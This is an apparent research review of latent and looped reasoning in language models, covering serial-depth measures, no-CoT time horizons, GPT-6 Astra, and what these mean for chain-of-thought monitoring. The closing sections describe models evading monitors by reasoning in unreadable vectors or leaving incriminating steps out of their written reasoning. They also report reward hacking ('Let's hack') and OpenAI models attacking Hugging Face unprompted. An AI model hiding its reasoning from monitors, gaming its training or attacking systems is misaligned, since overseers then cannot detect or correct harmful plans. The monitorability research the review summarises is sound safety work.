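Finished models allow a comparison on harder problems, but only a rough one, because their training differs. Marchenko and colleagues tested several with the same software. On AIME 2025, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking solved 73.7 percent of the problems at least once in ten attempts, and SmolLM3-3B, an ordinary model, solved 71.1 percent. On LiveCodeBench, Ouro scored 50.3 percent and SmolLM3 scored 31.3 percent. Ouro uses more than three times as many weights per token, counting every loop, so its lead on AIME is small given the extra computation. Its coding lead is large, though differences in training data could explain much of it.

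### How large the comparisons get

The next table gives the largest comparison with written reasoning for each approach, drawing on results from earlier sections as well.

| Approach | Model size | Latent method | Written rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous thoughts (Latent-GRPO) | 7B | 41.7% on four benchmarks | 37.5%, same base model |
| LOTUS | 3B | 70.0% on GSM8K | 71.5%, same base model |
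| Soft tokens | 70B | 82.4% on maths and science | 81.3%, same model |
| Abstract tokens | 8B | 24.4% on AIME 2025 | 25.6%, same base model |
| Loops added in fine-tuning | 9B | 66.3% on five benchmarks | 67.6%, same base model |
| Pretrained loops (Inkling 2 Mini) | 26B, 3.4B active | Level on a broad index | Qwen3.8 27B |
| Text diffusion (DiffusionGemma) | 26B, about 4B active | 69.1% on AIME 2026 | 88.3%, Gemma 4 26B A4B |

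Filler tokens are left out because the tests on large models compared them with answering directly, not with written reasoning. The gains for soft tokens and Latent-GRPO may come from a stopping rule and a weak written-reasoning baseline rather than from latent reasoning. Inkling 2 Mini matched a strong rival with less computation, partly because it uses a mixture of experts. GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses loops, is a far stronger model than any of these, but measuring what the loops contribute would require comparing it with a version trained the same way and run without them.

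## Why is latent reasoning hard to train and scale?

Written reasoning is easy to train because the data contains every step in advance, so a model can learn from all the steps at once and compare each one with a correct token. But a model has to compute continuous thoughts in order, and no dataset lists what they should be. Looped models can learn from ordinary text, but their training is less stable, and they are awkward to serve when tokens need different numbers of loops. Researchers have partial fixes for all of these problems, but have mostly tested them on small models.

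### Seven passes instead of one

Suppose a training example has a 25-token written solution. The model processes all 25 tokens together, with a mask that stops each position from using later ones. A single forward pass gives a prediction and an error signal at every position. This is called teacher forcing, because each prediction is based on the correct preceding text instead of the model's own output.

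Continuous thoughts don't exist until the model computes them, so for a training example with six of them, the model needs six passes to produce them in order and a seventh to read the remaining text and compute the loss. The error signal then travels back through all seven passes, which is called backpropagation through time. The software has to keep each pass's intermediate results in memory until the error signal reaches that pass.

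Amos and colleagues avoid this with Thinking States, a method that ties the model's thoughts to text. It matches each written step to the earliest part of the question from which the step follows. One small block learns to write the step, and another compresses it into vectors that the model adds to the next part of the question. Because the training data contains the steps, the researchers can compute all the vectors beforehand and train the model on the whole question in one pass. Thinking States scored 42.2 percent on GSM8K, about ten points more than Coconut on the same model but 18 less than written reasoning. It also needs training data that matches each step to its place in the question, which the researchers got from a stronger model or from hand-written rules.

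### Updating all the thoughts at once

Wu, Teng and Tu (2025), in *Parallel Continuous Chain-of-Thought with Jacobi Iteration*, kept the continuous thoughts but changed the order of the work. Jacobi iteration is an old technique for solving equations, which guesses every unknown and then updates all the guesses together. Their method, PCCoT, applies it as follows:

1. The software places a row of identical placeholder vectors after the question, one for each thought.
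2. One pass computes a hidden state at every position.
3. Each placeholder's input becomes the latest hidden state from the position before it, and another pass updates them all in parallel.
4. Step 3 repeats a fixed number of times.

Each pass makes one more thought identical to the one that sequential computation would produce. With six thoughts, seven passes reproduce Coconut's computation exactly but save nothing. The saving comes from stopping early. There was reason to doubt that this would work, because *Accelerating Feedforward Computation via Parallel Nonlinear Equation Solving* (2020) found that Jacobi iteration helps least when each step depends mainly on the one before.

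The table shows results for GPT-2. PCCoT used 24 thoughts and four passes, while the sequential version used 12 thoughts and 13 passes. The last column is the time taken to read a batch of 100 questions and reason about them.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Training hours | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 44.1 | 4.4 | 1.35 |
| No thoughts | 37.8 | 11.2 | 0.04 |
| 24 pause tokens | 39.3 | 11.9 | 0.04 |
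| Sequential thoughts | 48.2 | 24.9 | 0.44 |
| PCCoT | 49.5 | 13.7 | 0.20 |

Every method except written reasoning used CODI's training, which takes about 11 hours even with no latent thoughts because it also trains the model as a teacher. Sequential thoughts added nearly 14 hours, and PCCoT added 2.5. PCCoT's scores also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points instead of 1.6.

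Accuracy was usually best with about three passes after the first, and with more than six it fluctuated heavily between runs. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is why sequential methods, which need another pass for every thought, can't use many thoughts.

In an untrained model, PCCoT's thoughts changed less with each pass until they settled, but in trained models they kept fluctuating, so the method doesn't seem to work by quickly approximating the sequential thoughts. It probably has more in common with LOTUS, which loops over a block of latent positions. PCCoT's benefit shrank in a larger model. With Llama 3.2 1B, it scored 53.4 percent, only a point more than the same training with no thoughts, while written reasoning scored 61.6 percent.

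### When thoughts become copies of each other

Faster training still doesn't specify what a thought should contain. If the loss depends only on the answer, it doesn't penalize two identical thoughts as long as the answer is right.

In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Coconut with increasing numbers of latent steps. Accuracy on GSM8K generally improved up to four steps, then collapsed to 12.5 percent at five. In the failed model, the latent vectors had become nearly identical and had drifted away from the centre of the token embeddings. They decoded mostly to numbers, with almost no operators such as plus or minus. For the lamp problem, such a model might retain the 3, the 4 and the 10 but not which of them to multiply.

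The paper attributes the collapse to the lack of supervision for individual steps. The collapse seems to be a failure of some training runs rather than a fixed limit, because Coconut scored 36.6 percent in the paper's main results, apparently with the same number of steps.

SIM-CoT adds a second language model during training, called the auxiliary decoder. It receives only the thought for step *k*, written *z*ₖ, and has to write out that step, *s*ₖ. If *x* is the question and *y* the answer, the total loss is

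−λ₁ Σ log *p*(*s*ₖ | *z*ₖ) − λ₂ log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ),

where the sum covers all the steps, the last term uses all the thoughts, and λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. In the version of the lamp problem with 10 loose lamps, the decoder has to write "3 × 4 = 12" from the first thought and "12 + 10 = 22" from the second. It can't do both from identical vectors, so a collapse now raises the loss. The decoder's error signal flows back through the thoughts into the main model. After training, the researchers discard the decoder, so it adds no cost when the model answers.

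| Model and method | Without SIM-CoT | With SIM-CoT | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 33.2 | 42.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CODI | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CODI | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

These GSM8K scores fit the explanation, since Coconut gains much more than CODI, which already gets some guidance from its teacher. SIM-CoT also kept training stable with up to eight steps, though Wei and colleagues reported the best result for each number of steps, which could hide failed runs.

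Supervising each step, as SIM-CoT does, doesn't always close the gap with written reasoning in larger models. On one set of arithmetic problems, the best SIM-CoT model is two points more accurate than written reasoning with GPT-2 but about eight points less accurate with Llama 3.1 8B. On three other sets, however, the 8B model averaged 65.2 percent with SIM-CoT and 62.6 percent with written reasoning.

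### Unfamiliar inputs and forgetting

Coconut uses a model's final hidden state in place of an input embedding, but pretraining doesn't require the two to look alike. The hidden state is used to score the next token, while the embedding starts a new computation. This substitution is easier in GPT-2 because it uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output scores. Many larger models have separate matrices, which may be one reason continuous thoughts work less well in them.

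In *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, Liu, Min and Cheng (2026) attribute unstable training, and thoughts that become too similar, to the mismatch between hidden states and the token embeddings a model normally takes as input. Their method uses the model's predictions to combine each hidden state with information from the token embeddings, so that the next input is closer to those the model was trained on.

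Soft tokens are mixtures made entirely of familiar embeddings, but they can still fail when fed back repeatedly. *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) shows that this can happen even if the transformer's layers preserve the mixture perfectly. Suppose a mixture gives two words weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and each word's next score is its weight times a fixed number. If that number is 4, softmax turns the larger weight into 0.69, then 0.82, then 0.93, and the second word almost disappears. If it is 1, the larger weight falls to 0.55 and then 0.52, so the mixture loses the information about which word was more likely. In Backour's tests, pretrained models mostly fell into the first case, where one word takes over.

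Training on unfamiliar inputs can also make a model worse at what it already does well. Wei and colleagues cite earlier reports that curriculum training causes larger models to forget, and they prefer CODI for these models because it keeps them closer to their original behaviour. They report that stepwise internalisation raised GPT-2's score on GSM8K from 19.1 to 30.1 percent but lowered Llama 3.2 1B's from 28.8 to 19.0. That drop is consistent with forgetting, but a poorly tuned schedule could also produce it.

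### Why reinforcement learning needs probabilities

Reinforcement learning could reduce the need for written solutions, but, as with soft tokens, it needs attempts that differ and a probability for each step. If a model wrote "22" and an update raises the probability of that step from 0.60 to 0.66, the ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.1. Many training methods use this ratio to keep updates small.

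A continuous thought has no probability for reinforcement learning to raise or lower directly. Hao and colleagues note that Coconut's next-token distribution is undefined in latent mode. The reward can still adjust the thoughts through the probabilities of the answer's tokens, but repeated attempts at a question produce identical thoughts, so training can't compare different lines of thought.

The usual solution, as with soft tokens, is to make the thoughts random. *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) samples each thought from a Gaussian distribution, and CoLaR also uses a random output layer, according to *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025).

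These probabilities are very sensitive to small updates because a vector contains so many numbers. Suppose a thought has 2,048 numbers, each with independent Gaussian noise, and an update moves the centre of each distribution by a tenth of a standard deviation. The log of the ratio of new to old probability then averages −2,048 × 0.1² / 2, or about −10.2, so a thought sampled before the update typically becomes about 28,000 times less likely. Training therefore needs very small updates or new attempts after each one.

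Looped models that write ordinary tokens don't have this problem, but standard reinforcement learning rewards only the prediction from the last loop. RLTT rewards the predictions from every loop. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) report in *Looped Transformers* that RLTT brought Ouro-2.6B-Thinking to 86.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 71.6 percent for training on the last loop alone. Answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, so some of the gain may come from the model finishing its answers sooner.

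### Many gradients for one set of weights

When a model runs a layer four times, the layer's weights get four gradients, which add up to one update. If all four gradients point the same way, the update is four times as large. The model then uses the updated weights four times, so the output can change 16 times as much as it would if the layer ran once. Four separate layers would each get their own gradient and apply it once, so the output could change only four times as much.

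*DeepLoop* (2026) compensates by giving each layer's existing state *h* more weight relative to the layer's update *f*. As *ARLoop* (2026) gives the formula, the new state is

Norm(α*h* + *f*(Norm(*h*))), with α = √(2*N*),

where *N* counts every layer run, including repeats. An earlier rule for ordinary deep models uses the fourth root of 2*N*. For 12 layers and four loops, *N* is 48, so α is 9.8 instead of 3.1. In models the size of GPT-2 Small and Medium, DeepLoop lowered the validation loss at every loop count above one.

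Looped models can be unstable even before training begins. Separate layers with random weights push the hidden state in unrelated directions, so its size grows with the square root of the number of layers. A repeated layer pushes in similar directions each time, so the growth is proportional to the number of loops. *Loop-μP* (2026) therefore divides each update to the hidden state by the number of loops rather than by its square root, which for 16 loops means dividing by 16 instead of 4.

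Normalisation alone may not keep training stable. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) found that gradients oscillated and hidden states grew out of control even with normalisation in every layer. Large training runs can also become unstable. Ouro's developers cut its loops from eight to four because of loss spikes.

Memory is another constraint. With 32 loops of its four core layers, Huginn would have to store results from 128 layer runs to send the error signal back through every loop. Sending it back through only the last eight loops reduces this to 32, but then training can't directly teach an early loop to store something for a much later one. This may matter little in a model whose state settles. In the toy version of Huginn, where each loop halves the old state, a change made eight loops before the end has only 0.4 percent of its original effect on the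 final state.

### Serving tokens with different loop counts

Stopping early on easy tokens saves computation only if the model can still make good predictions at that point. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) ran Nanbeige4.2-3B with one loop instead of its usual two, and its scores fell to zero. Training can prevent this by also computing a loss on the earlier loops. In the two-loop version of Google's Gemma that Le and colleagues describe, increasing the weight on the first loop's loss from 0.01 to 0.05 raised accuracy after that loop from 42.1 to 46.0 percent, and accuracy after the second loop from 52.4 to 52.6 percent. A weight of 0.30 raised first-loop accuracy to 48.5 percent but lowered second-loop accuracy to 52.2 percent.

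Doing less computation doesn't automatically make a server faster. Loading a model's weights often takes longer than computing with them, so servers process many users' tokens in one batch. Standard software is built to run the same operations on every token in the batch. If some tokens stop after two loops and others need four, the batch shrinks, but loading the weights takes just as long.

*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) solved this by forming a new batch after every loop. When a token leaves, another user's token takes its place. The two can be on different loops because all loops use the same weights. The system also decides one loop ahead which tokens will leave, so the GPU doesn't wait while the software prepares the next batch.

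If *B* is the cost of the layers outside the loop, *F* the cost of one loop, *r* the maximum number of loops and *d* the average, the largest possible speedup in writing text is

(*B* + *rF*) / (*B* + *dF*).

For Ouro, *B* is close to zero, so an average of 2.5 loops instead of four would make it up to 1.6 times as fast. If reading prompts takes 20 percent of the total time, the overall speedup falls to about 1.4. Schwethelm and colleagues achieved up to 99 percent of the estimated maximum on Ouro and 83 to 96 percent on Huginn, where bringing in new tokens takes more computation because of the extra layers outside the loop.

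The engine in *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?* (2026) supports early stopping, but Ouro ran all four loops for every token in the paper's tests.

### Passing results from one token to the next

Some new designs carry a result from one token into the computation of the next, so the chain of computation can grow with the text. Training them exactly would require processing the text one token at a time, so most of them need a substitute method that processes tokens in parallel.

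*Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a training method similar to PCCoT's. Each training pass processes the whole text in parallel and takes its recurrent inputs from the previous pass. When generating text, the model uses the exact sequential version. The paper also tests inserting one continuous thought after every token. With equal training computation, this model needed 0.718 bits to predict each byte of text, compared with 0.729 for a model with two loops and 0.717 for an ordinary model twice as deep. It had about 46 percent fewer parameters than the deeper model, but because of the extra passes, it was trained on only half as many distinct tokens.

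In most looped models, a token's second loop needs the result of its first. In the fastest designs in *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026), every loop starts again from the token's embedding and receives the previous loop's results only through the keys and values of earlier tokens. Two loops over a 4,096-token text therefore take two parallel training passes instead of 4,096 sequential steps.

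When generating text, the model runs its layers only once for each new token. It computes each token using stored results from earlier tokens, which were themselves computed from the results of tokens before them, so the depth of computation grows along the text. In a test with 113 million parameters, a 4,096-token prompt and 64 new tokens, the model took 997 milliseconds, compared with 1,001 for an ordinary model.

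The researchers also trained larger models on 400 billion tokens. With 700 million parameters, their main design scored 2.5 points higher on average than an ordinary model across ten benchmarks, and it reached the ordinary model's final loss with 1.7 times fewer tokens. But in their small models, each training step took about twice as long as for an ordinary model, so using less data probably doesn't shorten training. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense, so it's unclear whether the design improves multi-step reasoning.

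*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a model that gives up parallel training for half of its computation. Its 48-layer encoder reads known text in parallel, but its 48-layer decoder passes its final state from each token to the next, so it has to process even the prompt and the training text in order. After 1,000 tokens, the decoder's chain is 48,000 layers long, though each token uses only 96 layers in total. During training, the error signal has to travel back through the whole sequence.

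Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computation in this design, because after every weight update the software has to recompute all the decoder's states from the start of the prompt before it can calculate the new probabilities. Zhang says the gains in reasoning, hardware efficiency and reinforcement learning "remain to be established".

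## How much can current models work out without writing it down?

Researchers can calculate how many steps a model's design allows between one readable token and the next. They can also test which tasks a model solves without written reasoning, and how long a person would need for the same tasks. The calculated limit has grown slowly in open models. Tested ability has risen much faster, from about 3 minutes of human work for GPT-5.5 to probably between 8 minutes and an hour for GPT-6 Astra. Better text prediction seems to explain part of this rise. Astra's reported loops probably explain another part, but public evidence doesn't show how much.

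### Counting the steps a design allows

To calculate opaque serial depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a model as a circuit. Each gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path that doesn't pass through anything people can read. The lamp problem has a depth of three, but if the model writes "22" before the doubling, the depth falls to two.

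A gate takes at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two rounds, and adding *n* takes log₂ *n*, rounded up. The paper's worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output.

| Part | Multiply by weights | Add up | Activation function | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
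| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total opaque depth is 9. It would still be 9 if the network ran ten times and each output went back in as readable text, but it would be 90 if those outputs were numbers that nobody could interpret.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the depth ranges from 4,490 with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 with 27 billion, at the longest text each can handle. The largest model's depth is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* for *T* tokens, so doubling the text adds only 20 steps. Reasoning in continuous thoughts multiplies the depth by the number of thoughts. A model that could store vectors permanently, read them later and build on them would have no fixed limit on its depth.

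All of these figures are upper bounds, because finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable. The researchers released an automatic calculator, whose results are about 28 percent higher than their hand calculations. They conclude from one of its results that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than ordinary ones. But for Gemma 4, the calculator gives a higher bound for the 26B mixture-of-experts model (21,235) than for the ordinary 31B model (13,750). Modest differences in these bounds are therefore weak evidence that one design has more depth than another.

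### Which text counts as readable?

Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted a rule that developers could apply before training a model. In their version, NLS depth, a step counts as readable if it meets three conditions. The model must have learned to produce its tokens from material people understand, it must use only those tokens, and developers must not have trained it to treat them as some other kind of data. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens,

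NLS depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. The table applies this to an imaginary model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens.

| Design | NLS depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 5,160 |
| Text eight times as long | 5,340 |
| All layers run twice | 10,320 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts | 5,160,000 |

Across open models, NLS depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. No open model that writes a chain of thought has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Developers have mostly added serial computation by having models write more. Doubling NLS depth with a loop would equal years of growth at the recent rate.

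Two recent Chinese models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have unusually high depth for their number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues find Kimi-K3's design somewhat concerning, but they attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to a flaw in their measure, which counts long chains of operations that do very little.

NLS depth limits how much a model could compute without writing it down, so a model's ability can grow while its depth stays the same. Through stepwise internalisation, GPT-2 learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without written steps, but its depth didn't change. Depth also stays the same if reinforcement learning turns a model's written reasoning into gibberish, because the rule is based only on where the tokens got their meaning.

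DiffusionGemma passes on a vector for each position along with its draft, and its depth depends heavily on whether those vectors count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* puts the depth at 608,016 if they are unreadable, 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model it is built on. If they are readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The higher figure assumes the maximum number of passes, and in normal use it would be roughly seven to ten times Gemma 4's.

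The paper's experiments support the lower figure. When the researchers limited each vector to information about tokens with a probability of at least 3 percent, the model did as well as before on maths, science and coding. Most of those tokens were guesses at which word would end up in that position or a nearby one. Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless count DiffusionGemma as deep, because its vectors were never tied to human text the way tokens are. The DeepMind result applies to one trained model, and the researchers warn that heavy reinforcement learning could make such vectors much harder to read.

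### Timing models against people

Performance tests measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person. In Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved half of the maths problems that would take a person 3.5 minutes, without writing out any reasoning. This measure, the no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) time horizon, had been doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, for a typical entrant in the AIME competition.

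In June 2026, Gould, Ward and colleagues extended the approach in *Think Fast* to more than 30 benchmarks, including chess, crosswords, science questions, coding and spotting sabotage. They corrected the scores for lucky guesses and fitted a curve to success rates at different human times. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵃ),

where *h* is the time horizon and *a* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at 3 minutes and *a* at 0.5, a model would solve 67 percent of 45-second tasks, 50 percent of 3-minute tasks and 33 percent of 12-minute tasks.

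The study found that the horizon doubled about once a year and reached 3.0 minutes with GPT-5.5. The 95 percent interval for that model runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes, so the estimate is very rough.

### What is known about Astra's design

The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. The article compared the design to Huginn, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki did not deny that the model uses recurrence.

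Pachocki's figure rules out a model that loops dozens of times through a full-sized stack of layers. It still allows a large increase over Astra's immediate predecessors, which Sheffield and colleagues think may have been shallower than GPT-4. If GPT-4 had a depth of 6,000 and the model before Astra had 4,000, Astra could have 12,000, three times its predecessor's depth. OpenAI hasn't published the number of layers or loops.

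### Astra outgrows the tests

Researchers ran Astra on 37 benchmarks from the *Think Fast* set. It did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them and scored 19.5 points higher on average. The table shows some of the scores in percent, along with the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which Astra succeeds half the time. The sabotage row gives the share of sabotage cases caught at a false alarm rate of 1.5 percent.

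| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| KenKen (arithmetic grids) | 3 | 15 | 15 seconds |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 | 28 seconds |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 | 1.2 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 | 1.5 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 55 | 5.7 minutes |
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 | 24 minutes |
| Spotting sabotage from an agent's actions | 56 | 54 | 2.6 hours |
| Chains of up to 10 lookups | 63 | 100 | Too easy to estimate |
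| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 | Too easy to estimate |

These horizons run from seconds to hours, so a single overall figure hides that range. It is also hard to calculate, because Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten benchmarks and the set has few long tasks that would show where it starts to fail. Fitting the curve to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with an interval that started at 13 minutes and had no upper limit. The fitted *a* was only 0.28, which implausibly implies that Astra would solve about 35 percent of 25-hour tasks without writing anything.

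To get a more plausible fit, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The horizon fell to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. When they instead removed the benchmarks that were too easy, the horizon was 9 minutes. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes.

The upper end of that range depends heavily on how many imaginary failed benchmarks the researchers add. With one instead of ten, the middle estimate is over an hour, and with 20 it is between 13 and 28 minutes. The lower end is more secure and stays between about 6 and 11 minutes however many they add. A critic of the method objected that Astra might well solve half of real tasks that take two to four hours. The researchers replied that Astra already fails many short puzzles and would presumably fail longer ones of the same kind. Both points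 are reasonable, and only new tests with long tasks can settle the matter.

Contamination could also inflate the scores, if Astra saw the questions or very similar ones in training. One researcher suspected this after Astra did unusually well on questions that chain several facts, but largely dropped this explanation after testing Astra on newly invented ones. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain this skill, but they could still have raised the scores on the published maths problems.

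Filler raises Astra's maths score further, so the results without it understate what the model can do without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, has found a similar trend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

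### Better text prediction brings better hidden reasoning

Pretraining may improve this ability without anyone intending it. Suppose a web page describes the lamp problem and then gives the total as $44 without showing the working. A model that predicts "44" confidently has to do the arithmetic in a single pass. Text often leaves out the working like this, so a model that gets better at predicting text probably also gets better at calculating without written steps.

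The usual measure of prediction is perplexity. For *N* tokens, it is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4. Lower is better.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought, and that some changes to the architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

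Later that month, Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure for comparing developers' models and setting safety standards, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. On December 5, draganover (2026) collected evidence in a LessWrong post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, that improvements in perplexity consistently go with stronger abilities without chain of thought. draganover asks every leading developer to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

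The link is plausible, but the correlation doesn't establish its cause. Larger models usually have lower perplexity and more layers, and either the extra knowledge or the extra depth could help them answer without writing out their steps.

### How much do the loops add?

OpenAI's trend line for predicting scores from perplexity includes Astra, which pulls the line towards Astra's own score. The December analysis recalculated the line without Astra, according to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post. Astra then scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about 8 above it on another. The same summary gives a horizon of 25 minutes for an internal OpenAI model, with a range of 15 to 50 minutes.

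If those second-hand figures are right, general improvement in text prediction doesn't fully explain Astra's results. Loops may explain the rest, but so may changes in Astra's training data or later training. A gap in standard deviations can't be converted into minutes of human work.

A few loops could plausibly help a model chain facts together. An ordinary model that finds a fact in its late layers has few layers left to look up a second fact that depends on it. A looped model can use its early layers again with the first fact already in its hidden state, as Ouro seems to do. This would also explain why Astra does so well on chained facts even though its total depth is at most twice GPT-4's.

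Astra's gains only partly match what one would expect from extra depth. Lookup chains and causal reasoning improved greatly, but Sudoku and KenKen, which also need many dependent steps, rose by only 6 and 12 points. Huginn is another reason for caution, since even with 32 loops it solved less than 5 percent of GSM8K without written steps. Loops seem to be effective only in a capable model.

Raschka argues that capability is the better explanation for Astra's shorter chains of thought. Stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need less text. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80 percent more tokens than the stronger Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable because it writes less. This is a good explanation of how much a model writes, but it is less useful for explaining Astra's scores when it writes nothing. OpenAI's own November study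 found that architecture can affect performance in that case.

Some proposals would slow AI development by limiting perplexity. Such a limit would probably also slow the growth of hidden reasoning, but a developer could still increase hidden reasoning by changing the architecture while keeping perplexity the same.

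## What is lost when the reasoning cannot be read?

Written reasoning can reveal what a model intends as well as what it does. If that reasoning moves into vectors, developers can still watch the model's actions, but they may not be able to tell whether an action was planned or a mistake. GPT-6 Astra already gives monitors less to read than its predecessor did, mostly because it writes less. OpenAI doesn't think the architecture is the main cause, but it hasn't published enough for outsiders to check. Proposed substitutes for reading the reasoning have either worked only in small experiments or still need written text.

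### Why text should show intent

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, set out the main argument for monitoring written reasoning. The paper has about 40 authors, including Jakub Pachocki, Ryan Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda, who all later took part in the dispute over Astra. Its argument rests on four premises:

1. The most serious harms, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights out of a company, take a lot of planning.
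2. An ordinary transformer can't fit a long chain of dependent steps into its layers, so it has to write some of them down.
3. People can understand what it writes, because it learned to use words from human text.
4. Training rewards the answer and not the reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look innocent.

If all four hold, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning can often catch a dangerous plan before the model carries it out. The monitor is usually another language model.

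Korbak and colleagues distinguish between models that need to write their reasoning and models that only tend to. In the lamp problem, the toy model with layers for only two rounds of arithmetic has to write "22 lamps" before it can double the number. A model with more layers might write the same words out of habit, but could get the right answer without them. Monitoring can still catch misbehaviour that a model writes down out of habit, but when the model doesn't need to write its reasoning, finding no misbehaviour there is poor evidence that the model is safe.

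In practice, models have often been surprisingly open in their written reasoning, and some wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concluded that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Readable reasoning also helps after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to piece together what had happened, according to Kahn's September 2026 *Fortune* article on Astra.

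### Do the premises hold?

Korbak and colleagues treat the first premise as an open question. Some dangerous acts take little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust models with important work. The rise in no-CoT time horizons also shows that fewer tasks now require written reasoning.

The second premise is true of ordinary transformers by design, but not of models that feed back continuous thoughts. It holds less strongly for models with a few loops. Sheffield and colleagues expect that models with a lot of hidden reasoning would also be harder to interpret, because they might follow several lines of thought at once or use concepts that people don't have. This is still a prediction, and researchers can already decode much of what small latent models and DiffusionGemma hold in their vectors.

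The third premise has a gap, because readable text can still be incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes health questions where a patient's opinion in the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning appeared to justify them independently. A model that needs to write out its reasoning may still be able to omit the incriminating part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra is hard to monitor*, compares this to a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police can read. The notebook is still useful for harmless notes, such as train times and the price of eggs.

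OpenAI has tried to protect the fourth premise since its first reasoning model. But Pachocki explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which can put indirect pressure on the reasoning. Anthropic's problem was more direct. Mowshowitz notes that it accidentally trained on its models' chains of thought, which may be why Claude models used to have much more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's models did.

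### How much harder is Astra to monitor?

OpenAI tested Astra with a set of evaluations from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Astra performs a task, and a monitor answers a question about what it did. Some tests add a hint to the prompt and ask whether it influenced the answer. Others ask which steps the model took, or whether it cheated. The score is

g-mean² = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared).

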